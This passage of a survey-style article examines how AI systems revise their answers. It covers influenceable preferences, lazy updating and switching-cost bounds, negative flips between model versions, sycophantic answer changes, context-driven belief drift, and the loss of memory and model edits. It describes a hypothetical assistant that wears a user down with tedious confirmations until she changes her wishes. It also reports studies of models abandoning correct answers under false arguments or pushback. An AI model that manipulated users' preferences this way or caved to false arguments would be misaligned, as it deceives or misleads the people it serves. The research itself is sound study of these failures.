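The bounds above also assume that the target moves independently of what the learner does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person has one of a family of reward functions at any time, and the system's actions can affect which one. The same event can therefore be good by the reward function she had before the system influenced her and bad by the one she has afterwards. The paper shows that existing alignment methods may reward questionable influence in this situation.

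Suppose the user wants confirmation for eight of the ten request types, and the assistant makes every confirmation so tedious that she eventually tells it to go ahead with everything. Over the next 1,000 requests, 100 of each type, it makes no mistakes by her current wishes but 800 by her original ones. Dynamic regret doesn't reveal the problem because it compares each answer with what she wants at the time, and the variation budget doesn't reveal it because her wishes changed only once.

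The drift results suggest why a system could do this without anyone intending it. The error rate under drift grows like √Δ, so a system can make fewer mistakes if the user's preferences stop changing. Training that rewards a low error count therefore also rewards any behaviour that makes her more predictable, such as showing her only one kind of hotel until she stops wanting others.

A designer can't avoid the problem by banning all influence on preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly form their preferences through choosing, using tools and answering questions. For example, people judge a medical treatment differently if they hear its survival rate instead of its death rate. A confirmation dialogue therefore also affects the preference it is meant to identify. Some deliberate influence is also widely accepted, such as helping people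 stop smoking.

### Which changes should count

Son and colleagues give priority to preferences at the time of training, and acknowledge that a model that then stays fixed will serve its later users according to past preferences. Counting only a user's current preferences respects her if she has changed her mind for good reasons, but it also means accepting the result of the tedious dialogues. That result would be ruled out if only her original preferences counted, but she would then be held to views she may have outgrown.

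Keswani and colleagues argue that the reason a person's preference changed determines whether an AI system should learn from their earlier or later answers. Many of their more consistent participants based their decisions on fewer facts in later sessions. If this was because they were tired, the system should learn from their earlier, more careful answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should learn from the later ones. The choices look the same in both cases, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons.

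Kanwal and Tran focus on how a person's preferences develop over time. They want the changes to be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. They also distinguish passing wants from goals, identity and values, which usually change more slowly. For example, a user in a hurry may want to skip a confirmation without having changed her view of what the assistant should do in general. Klassen and colleagues likewise propose judging a system by how well it satisfies people over a whole course of events, as described in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026).

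Developers who update a model repeatedly also have to decide which old rules new feedback may override. *LifeAlign* (2025) aims to adapt a model to new preferences while preserving what it learned from earlier ones. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) asks whether high-level safety rules should take precedence over newer preferences. If they do, a user could keep changing her hotel preferences, but her feedback could not remove a safety rule.

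Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, as agreed by the people it affects, instead of aiming to satisfy the user's preferences, partly because it is unclear what alignment with a person means once her preferences change. By such a standard, wearing the user down would be an error whatever she wanted afterwards. Counting mistakes would still require someone to specify which actions break the standard, and the agreed standard could change too.

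## Limiting how often the system revises itself

Even when a revision corrects a mistake, someone has to check the new rule or model version, and users may lose behaviour they relied on. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, note that frequent changes to a website can annoy its users. Mhaisen and Iosifidis (2026), in *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs*, add that some of the work, such as redeploying a model, is the same for a small change as for a large one.

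A system that revises only after mistakes makes few revisions if all feedback is true, because it eventually stops making mistakes. Noisy feedback sometimes contradicts even the best hypothesis, so the mistakes and revisions may never end.

### Always adopting the best hypothesis

Suppose the assistant estimates what its user usually pays for a hotel room by averaging her past bookings. If prices typically vary by $40 around the true average, the estimate is off by only about 40 cents after 10,000 bookings. But the estimate changes after nearly every booking, so a supervisor who had to approve each change would have thousands to review.

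In a fixed list of hypotheses, the leader is the one with the lowest total loss so far. *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* (2021) observes that, with two hypotheses, the leader changes whenever the difference between their total losses changes sign. Suppose the user has no settled view about public posts and in effect answers by coin toss. An assistant that always follows the leader then switches between "confirm first" and "go ahead" an average of about 40 times in 10,000 posts and gains nothing by switching.

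*Efficient algorithms for online decision problems* (Kalai and Vempala, 2005) gives a worse case. One of two hypotheses starts half an error behind, and the feedback then contradicts whichever is leading, so the leader is always wrong and the lead changes every round. If public posts made up one request in a hundred, the assistant could change its rule 100 times in 10,000 requests while its overall error rate stayed at about 1%.

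*Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) proves that a follow-the-leader learner's regret is at most the number of times its leader changes. Regret is therefore guaranteed to be low when the leader rarely changes, though it can also be low when the leader changes often. Leike and Hutter's system is an extreme example, since it switched forever between two hypotheses while its predictions converged.

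### Lazy leader-following

Kalai and Vempala's "Follow the Lazy Leader" adds a random perturbation once, at the start, so that the choice of hypothesis rarely changes. For a list of hypotheses, it works like this:

1. Choose a spacing, such as 100. For each hypothesis, draw a random first mark between 0 and 100, and place further marks at intervals of 100.
2. Keep track of each hypothesis's true total loss, but round it up to that hypothesis's next mark.
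3. Use the hypothesis with the lowest rounded total.

Suppose the marks for "confirm first" are 37, 137, 237 and so on, and the marks for "go ahead" are 82, 182, 282 and so on. Each answer about a public post counts as one error against one of the two rules.

| True errors (confirm, go ahead) | Rounded errors | Rule in use |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 28 | 37, 82 | confirm first |
| 36, 37 | 37, 82 | confirm first |
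| 38, 37 | 137, 82 | go ahead |
| 80, 81 | 137, 82 | go ahead |
| 82, 83 | 137, 182 | confirm first |

The rule can change only when a true total passes a mark, which happens about once in 100 posts.

The rounding does little harm on average. In any one round, it adds an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so the expected loss is the same as if the learner drew fresh random numbers every time. Kalai and Vempala bound that loss by comparing the learner with an imaginary one that sees each round's feedback before choosing. The imaginary learner would have no regret if there were no perturbation. When the perturbation is added, the real learner makes the same choice as the imaginary one in all but about 1% of rounds.

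For two hypotheses, T rounds and a spacing of h, the theorem bounds expected regret by T/h + 2h and the expected number of changes by T/h. The table gives both bounds for 10,000 posts.

| Spacing | Expected changes, at most | Expected regret, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 300 |
| 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 500 | 20 | 1,020 |

The guarantee requires that the feedback not depend on the learner's random marks. An opponent who watches the learner could work out where the marks are and exploit them. Drawing fresh random numbers prevents this but makes the learner change often again.

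*Prediction by Random-Walk Perturbation* (2013) analyses another lazy method, in which each hypothesis's perturbation takes a random step every round. With 1,024 hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, the method is expected to switch hypotheses at most about 1,500 times.

### Updating when information has doubled

The hotel estimate changes a little with each booking, so a designer needs a rule for when to adopt the new value. One such rule applies to linear models, where each option has d known attributes and the learner estimates d weights from noisy results. The learner keeps an information matrix, which *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026) defines as

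V = λI + Σ x xᵀ

Here x lists the attributes of an option the learner has tried, the sum covers all such options, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive starting value. The determinant of V is a single number that grows as the learner collects information. As it grows, the set of plausible weights tends to shrink.

*Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (2020) credits Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues with the idea of recomputing the policy only when this determinant has doubled. In the hotel example, the only weight is the average price and every booking counts equally, so with λ = 1 the determinant is one plus the number of bookings. The assistant therefore revises its estimate after 1, 3, 7, 15 bookings and so on, or 13 times in 10,000 bookings.

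In general, if each list of attributes has length at most 1, the determinant starts at λ^d and can't exceed (λ + T/d)^d after T rounds. The number of doublings is therefore at most

d · log2(1 + T/(λd))

For ten attributes and λ = 1, this allows at most 99 revisions in 10,000 rounds and 166 in a million. An outdated estimate is never much worse than a current one, because its uncertainty about any option is at most √2 times as large. *A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the method keeps regret near the optimal order of √T and describes extensions to reinforcement learning.

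The determinant depends on which options the learner has tried, not on how they turned out, so a surprising result can't trigger a revision by itself. Trying an unfamiliar kind of option can, because it adds information about weights the learner knows little about. For example, if the learner has tried thousands of city hotels, its first mountain cabin may trigger a revision.

### Revising at preset times

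Unlike the previous two methods, batching lets a supervisor know exactly when the next revision will come, because the system collects feedback continuously but revises itself only on fixed dates.

A simple version, called blocking, treats each batch as one large round. With S revisions in T rounds, each batch contains T/S rounds. A learner that would have regret on the order of √S over S ordinary rounds then has regret on the order of

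(T/S) · √S = T/√S

For 100 revisions in 10,000 rounds, the limit on regret is 1,000. Lazy leader-following has a limit of 300 for two hypotheses and the same expected number of revisions, so the supervisor accepts a higher limit on regret in exchange for a predictable schedule.

Much of the loss builds up between revisions. In *Lazy OCO* (2021), an opponent moves the best choice slightly away from the learner's current one in every round. The loss in each round is tiny, but these losses add up because the learner can't respond until its next permitted switch.

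Some problems need very few batches. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity* reports that on the order of log log T batches are enough when the options in each round come from a fixed random source. For T = 10,000, that is about four batches, ignoring constants.

The timing of updates also matters. *Rarely-switching linear bandits* (2019) compared a fixed update schedule with methods that time updates according to their current uncertainty. In its simulations, the fixed schedule had higher regret even though it made more changes.

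### The price when feedback is partial

With full feedback, the learner finds out after each round how every option would have done. It can then keep both regret and the number of switches on the order of √T, as the lazy leader does. With bandit feedback, it sees only the result of the option it chose. Dekel and colleagues prove that the lowest sum of regret and number of switches a learner can then guarantee is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. For T = 10,000 rounds, the two rates are 100 and about 464, leaving out constants.

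Blocking, in which the learner keeps one option for B rounds at a time, achieves the higher rate. Over T rounds, the learner switches at most T/B times, and its regret is on the order of √(TB). T/B and √(TB) are equal when B is the cube root of T. For 10,000 rounds, B is about 22 and both are about 464.

The lower bound comes from losses that rise and fall together. Suppose an assistant can use either of two booking sites, one always slightly cheaper than the other, and prices on both change with the season. An assistant that sees both prices can compare them every day, but one that sees only the price on the site it uses can't tell whether a high price is due to the site or the season. It learns about the difference only when it switches, and prices may have changed in the meantime. Dekel and colleagues construct a random sequence of losses in which each switch reveals very little, so the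 learner must either switch often or keep using the worse option for a long time.

They also work out how many switches an opponent can force if the learner's regret, not counting switching costs, is kept below a given limit. The table shows the result for 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Limit on regret | Switches an opponent can force |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 |
| 464 | 464 |
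| 1,000 | 100 |

If the cost of a switch rises from one unit to eight, the best guaranteed total doubles.

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) found that, for a fixed number of options, the exact order of the optimum is T^(2/3) divided by (log T)^(2/3), so simple blocking is not quite the best method. Gan's learner switches at random moments within each block and gives more weight to results close to a switch. On the booking sites, prices from the day before and the day after a switch would be more informative than prices a month apart, because the season would hardly have changed between them.

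### Negative flips between model versions

When a developer replaces a trained model, thousands of answers may change at once. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as

P(new version wrong | old version right)

They measured it for five updates of open-weight language models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The models have seven to nine billion parameters and came out between late 2023 and early 2025.

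| Test | Lowest flip rate | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 24.7% | 29.3% |
| GPQA (difficult science, multiple choice) | 29.4% | 47.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.6% | 23.6% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5.2% | 55.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | 10.1% | 14.0% |

Average accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Qwen3 scored 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5 but incorrectly answered 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had got right. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, the expected answer, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

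Some of these flips may reflect lucky guesses by the old versions, particularly on GPQA, where the models' accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) addresses this by sampling answers repeatedly and counting only changes too large for sampling variation to explain. A Llama update made answers reliably worse on 10.3% of 2,000 questions and reliably better on 11.0%. For a Qwen update, the figures were 12.7% and 15.3%. Average scores rose only slightly despite these much larger changes in both directions.

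Newer commercial models show similar problems. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how relevant texts were to search queries, using the same instructions for every version. With one set of instructions, exact agreement with human graders on a 2020 test collection fell from 60.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.7% for GPT-5 Mini, so the newer model must have lost at least 36% of the grades the older one got right. With the other set, agreement rose slightly. Where Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with the graders more often than version 3.1 did, the regression rate was still 5.7%. The researchers recommend validating instructions again after each model update, which adds work to every revision.

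An update to a model can also break software that uses it, even when the model's answers are still correct in substance. In a small manual study, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some versions of Claude added explanations when the prompt asked only for code, and one wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Average correctness scores can miss such changes.

### Reducing negative flips

A developer can train the new model partly to imitate the old one, or combine the answers of several models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) also describes a method in which the developer looks for the best new model whose flip rate is zero or below a chosen limit. The developer approximates this constraint by adding an imitation term to the training objective.

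*MUSCLE* (2024) trains a small adapter for each task, which reduced negative flips by up to 40% on multiple-choice tests and 27% on summaries. For image classifiers, *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) preserves the gap between the right class's score and the scores of other classes, so that small shifts don't change the answer. Preserving this gap may make the model worse at learning new classes.

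Another option is to keep the old model and send it the cases most likely to flip. Sheng and Lu sent it 10% of cases. On one mathematics test, sending the cases where the new model was least confident prevented 40% of the flips. But the old model also gets some cases wrong that the new one would have got right. In three examples, they chose the cases by comparing the two models' outputs. Only one showed a clear gain in accuracy, of 1.8 percentage points, and they had chosen which signal to use after seeing the results. None of these methods has a worst-case bound on flips in new cases.

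### Delayed corrections

A system that revises less often also responds more slowly when the user's wishes drift or suddenly change. If the hotel assistant revises only when its information doubles, it updates after 8,191 bookings and next after 16,383. If the user's budget falls just after the first of these updates, the assistant keeps using the old estimate for 8,192 bookings. When it does update, about half the bookings in its average still predate the change.

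Mhaisen and Iosifidis prove that a lazy learner that never restarts can have regret proportional to T after a single change in the target. Restarting at a fixed interval helps, as it did for the recommender with drifting users, but each restart can now add a switching cost. They therefore run copies of the learner that restart every 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and give more weight to copies with lower recent losses and fewer recent switches. The method then draws an action from the copies' combined recommendations, keeping the previous action as often as possible.

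If the target changes k times in T rounds, regret plus switching costs is at most on the order of √((k + 1)T), ignoring logarithms. For 12 changes in 10,000 rounds, that is about 360, compared with about 1,060 for the kind of lazy learner studied, whatever single restart interval it uses. The learner doesn't need k as an input, but it needs full feedback.

Limits on negative flips can delay corrections too. Suppose the user no longer wants to confirm travel bookings, and a new version correctly stops asking. A test still based on her old answers would count each of those bookings as a negative flip, so a strict limit could block the update until someone corrects the test.

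A fixed cap on revisions is riskier still. An assistant that may revise its rules only 12 times a year can't make a thirteenth revision until the next year, even if the user has just forbidden it to share her documents. A designer could reserve some revisions for new bans, or let bans take effect at once and leave other changes for the next scheduled revision.

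## Measured reversals in language models

The learners in the earlier sections keep every correction and change their answers only when feedback gives them a reason. The Bayesian learners' credences also never drift in a predictable direction. Developers don't build language models to meet these conditions, so researchers have to measure how far the models depart from them.

### Predictable drift in stated beliefs

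He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the lack of predictable drift in Bayesian credences into a test. A language model reasons about a question, and a second model, GPT-4o, reads the text and scores the belief it expresses at different points, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fit a line to the results from many questions:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

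The slope M is the Martingale Score, and for a Bayesian it should be close to zero. When the score is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. For example, if M is 0.1 and a model's beliefs in two claims start at 0.8 and 0.3, the change in the first belief will be 0.05 higher on average than the change in the second.

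Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, forecast real events, judged contested opinions from an online forum, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are for a single step of reasoning, so the drift over a whole answer could be larger. Instructions to think critically made almost no difference overall. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, no score differed significantly from zero, but these estimates were imprecise.

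In forecasting, models with Martingale Scores further from zero were less accurate. He and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. Models with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than that, and models with a Martingale Score around 0.04 did worse. The Martingale Score was not linked to accuracy in predicting paper acceptance, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves noisy.

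A model could also get a positive score merely because it words its first impression cautiously and its conclusion firmly. Random errors in GPT-4o's reading of the first belief are a less likely explanation, because they push the score down. If GPT-4o overestimates the first belief, the change that follows looks too low.

Entrenchment violates the assumption behind the limits on credence reversals, but it probably makes reversals rarer, because a belief that keeps moving in its initial direction seldom crosses back. A supervisor who sees few reversals therefore can't conclude that a model is updating well.

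### Giving up a correct answer

Language models can give up a correct answer after a single false argument, whereas weighted majority changes its answer only when the contrary feedback outweighs all earlier feedback. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 2,052 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option, with no sign that a user disagreed, and asked again. In a second version, they told the model that it had written the argument in an earlier session.

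| Model | Gave up correct answer | Same, if told the argument was its own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

Averaged over the models, the rate ranged across subjects from 20.9% for elementary mathematics to 80.8% for moral disputes. The length of the argument made little difference on average.

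The rates in the table are averages. Nikeghbal and colleagues came closer to a worst case by choosing, for each question, the argument that had misled the most models, which raised the average rate from 50.2% to 61.5%. They didn't test whether a correct argument leads a model to change a wrong answer, so a low rate could mean that a model rejects bad arguments in particular or arguments in general. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes.

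### What a flip rate mixes together

Some answers would have changed anyway. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separate these from the effect of a challenge by replaying the same conversation twice. Both replays contain the model's earlier answer and a request to answer again, but only one contains a line of pushback from the user. The effect of the pushback is

P(answer changes with pushback) − P(answer changes without it)

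The study included about 760,000 replays with eleven closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The questions were 240 short moral scenarios and a set of arithmetic problems. The control was necessary because Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on longer arithmetic problems even when nobody had objected.

The ranking of the models depended on the kind of pushback. On the moral scenarios, GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers rose by 38.1 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 4.7 when the user questioned the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points, respectively. Across ten models, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, so a model's resistance to one kind of pushback barely predicted its resistance to the other.

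The format of the answer also mattered. When Huang and Zhang asked for a yes or no, pushback often made models more likely to say "no", both when the question was whether an action was wrong and when it was whether the action was acceptable. Because "no" gives opposite verdicts on these two questions, a test that uses only one of them would count part of this shift as a change of verdict.

Most of the large effects came from close questions. The researchers asked each model about each moral scenario 21 times beforehand to see how evenly its answers split. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on scenarios where the answers were divided than on those where all 21 agreed. A test with many close questions will therefore produce a higher flip rate for the same model. But there were so many scenarios with full agreement that they still accounted for about half of the total effect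 in the three models that opinions moved most.

On arithmetic problems, which have right answers, the researchers could tell corrections from new mistakes. When given an opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. It mostly did this by redoing the calculation, and the changes made it more accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. It usually showed no calculation, and the changes made it less accurate.

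Whether a model should give way to an objection also depends on what it is trying to get right. If the user of the ten-request assistant objects to a purchase it made without asking, her objection shows that its rule doesn't match what she wants, and the assistant should change the rule. But her opinion about a sum is no evidence that a correct calculation is wrong. A system that learns preferences and also answers factual questions has to treat the same words differently in the two cases.

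### Changes that follow no correction

A learner that revises only after mistakes would keep the same answers throughout a long conversation in which nobody corrected it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after they did something else. In one experiment, pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions. In another, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words and then answered survey questions on topics such as gun control. They also gave the models tasks in which each available action implied a position, to see whether behaviour changed along with stated views.

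| Model | Stated view changed after debate | Action changed after debate | Stated view changed after reading | Action changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |
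| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |

Stated views and actions didn't always change together. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed more often than its stated views, so a supervisor who only asked for its opinion would have missed some of the changes. In longer conversations, stated views mostly shifted in the early rounds, while actions kept changing.

A reasonable reader may change their mind because of the arguments in a debate or book. Geng and colleagues tested whether relevant content caused the models' changes of view by blanking out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question. This had no consistent effect. Grok 4 still changed its view on 90% of the questions in this smaller test after reading conservative texts with 200 sentences blanked out. The general slant of a text may therefore matter more than its specific claims,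 although the method could have missed relevant passages that used different words.

The percentages simply compare answers before and after, so they include some of the random variation that Huang and Zhang's control removes. The researchers also asked the second set of questions immediately and didn't measure how long the changes lasted. The model's weights don't change, so the shift should disappear in a new conversation that starts without the earlier text. A system that saves its conversations could carry the shift forward.

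### Flips within a single answer

A model's answer can also change partway through its chain of thought. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped the reasoning of four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B after each sentence and made them answer immediately. A short-lived flip is a change of answer that the model undoes within a few sentences.

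Reasoning traces for multiple-choice and numerical problems averaged roughly three short-lived flips overall. Depending on the model, the average was 1.0 to 2.3 for multiple-choice problems and 3.4 to 5.8 for numerical ones. When the model had to choose a software tool, the average was always below 0.5.

For the multiple-choice and numerical problems, Datta and colleagues recorded whichever answer had the highest probability at each point. If two answers are almost tied, a tiny change in probability can swap them. Leike and Hutter's system for choosing the best hypothesis had the same weakness, and a similar remedy works here. Counting a change only once the new answer had lasted for several sentences reduced the average on numerical problems from 7–14 changes per trace to 1–3. Most of the flips therefore don't look like real changes of mind, and the user never sees them unless something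 interrupts the reasoning.

Qwen3-4B's last change of answer often came early, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after it. Nothing in the text marks a change as the last one, and the same is true of any learner that is right only in the limit. But the researchers trained a classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, to predict whether the current answer would be the final one. Stopping when the classifier was confident saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

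### Stated answers and internal beliefs

Flip rates measure changes in a model's output. They can't show whether a challenge overturned a settled belief or only changed what the model said. He et al. likewise use "belief" to mean what the text expresses.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) looked for signs of belief in the activations of 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a probe, a classifier that reads the activations and estimates the probability that the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. The statements were about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words.

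A model can give two statements similar probabilities but be more likely to abandon one of them when it assumes something else. Suppose the probe gives similar probabilities to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but the model hasn't ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo might not survive that assumption. The researchers combined each statement P that a model believed with every other statement x that it didn't reject, in the form "Given x, P". The graded stability of P is the share of these combinations in which its probability stays above the model's threshold for belief. Average stability was typically 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines. The probability of a statement on its own accounted for less than half of the variation in stability.

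The researchers then paired statements with nearly equal probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model three times on each. After every challenge they recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer had moved, in either direction. On average, it moved more for the less stable statement in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic. The evidence for most of these was weak, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations. In one other combination, it was entirely below zero. The differences were also small, typically one to three percentage points per challenge.

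So some internal property appears to be related to how easily an answer moves. But after each challenge, Dies and colleagues measured only the probability of the answer, not the probe's reading, so their results don't show whether the internal belief moved as well. A second way of estimating the conditional probabilities gave much higher stability scores but ranked the statements similarly, so the scores are better for comparing beliefs than for stating how stable any one of them is.

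The probes also show how closely models follow the rules of probability that Bayesian bounds assume. In every model and topic, at most 0.21% of the pairs of statements met all the consistency conditions exactly. The typical adjustment needed to meet them was between 1.5 and 6.2 percentage points per probability, so the models were close to consistent.

### Corrections that disappear

Mistake bounds assume that a correction has a permanent effect. But a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a correction affects its answers only while the text of that correction remains in its context. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes such corrections as "episodic". If a user tells the assistant to confirm purchases, and her next conversation begins without that instruction, the assistant can make the same mistake again. This can happen in every later conversation,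 so there is no limit on the number of mistakes, even if she has only one rule to teach it.

Partial forgetting also removes the limit. Suppose the ten-request assistant learns from every correction, but has a 20% chance of forgetting the right answer before the same type of request comes up again, and then gets it wrong. Over 1,000 requests, 100 of each type, it will make about 208 mistakes on average instead of ten. Reducing the chance of forgetting to 1% lowers the average to about 20, but the total still grows for as long as the assistant runs.

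Developers can add a memory by saving notes that later conversations load. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested this by giving AI agents three more attempts at 185 tasks that agents had previously failed. Of the tasks that an ordinary agent solved on the first of these attempts, it solved 52.4% again on the second and 42.9% on both the second and third. For an agent that stored lessons from its mistakes, the figures were 76.9% and 67.3%. The agent with memory solved 18.9% of all 185 tasks on all three attempts, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary agent. These figures imply that the agent with memory solved about 28% of the tasks on the first attempt, so it failed to find a repair more often than it failed to keep one.

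Memory can also preserve mistakes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that go along with a user's claim and save it for later. In one agent system, taking the claim back in conversation lowered the rate of later failures only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Editing the stored note lowered it to 30.3%, close to the rate in the paper's session-only comparison. So a user may believe she has corrected an assistant when the false note is still in its memory.

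*MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memory of an agent that handled text and images. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted records remained. The distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence for the answer, but by only 10 when other records or images supported it.

An agent's memory can also lose a correction. *KEEPER* (2026) follows two claims through one agent's notes. The agent recorded its location wrongly, corrected it, and later got it wrong again, which is a reversal in the strict sense. It also kept a false claim about the contents of a pot despite repeatedly observing that the pot was empty. The claim eventually dropped out of the notes, but the agent never recorded that it was false. This is a single example, so it does not show how often such errors happen.

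### Corrections stored in the model

Model editing changes a trained model so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. The new answer doesn't depend on the conversation, but later edits can damage earlier ones. *MEMOIR* (2025) compared several methods after 7,000 successive edits to a LLaMA-3 model, using a score where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Edited questions | Rephrased questions |
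|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| WISE | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| GRACE | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| MEMOIR | 0.92 | 0.85 |

GRACE kept every correction, but usually only for the original wording of the question. A user who had taught it an answer would often have to teach it again if she rephrased the question. A successful edit may therefore not mean that the model's belief has changed, since it may have learned only how to respond to one particular sentence.

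Edited models often lose older corrections first. *HiEdit* (2026) gives examples from a Llama 3 model with up to 20,000 edits, in which competing methods failed particularly on earlier edits. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in methods that change the weights directly, two of which fell to almost zero accuracy after 250 edits. The WISE method did equally badly on early and recent edits, which suggests that its edits interfered with each other.

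The losses aren't inevitable. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that its own method, StableEdit, remained effective after 500,000 edits on one test and two million on another, while several older methods fell to almost zero after far fewer edits. But an average score can hide the loss of a particular correction. *ForgetBench* (2026) retests every earlier edit at regular intervals as new ones are added. When the edits were independent facts, the failures were scattered across old and new edits, so a supervisor couldn't have predicted which corrections needed checking.

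Ordinary retraining can also remove edits, even when the new training data is unrelated to them. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) edited three older models, GPT-J, GPT2-XL and Llama 2, and then trained them further on other material. Training all the weights removed many more edits than LoRA and DoRA, two methods that train a small set of added weights. Edits made with AlphaEdit were easier to remove than those made with MEMIT. In one case, further training unexpectedly raised the share of successful edits by 3.4 percentage points.

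A developer can find such losses only by testing the new version, as with the negative flips between model versions. If a new version might lose everything the last one learned from the user, the ten-request assistant's limit of ten mistakes applies to each version separately.
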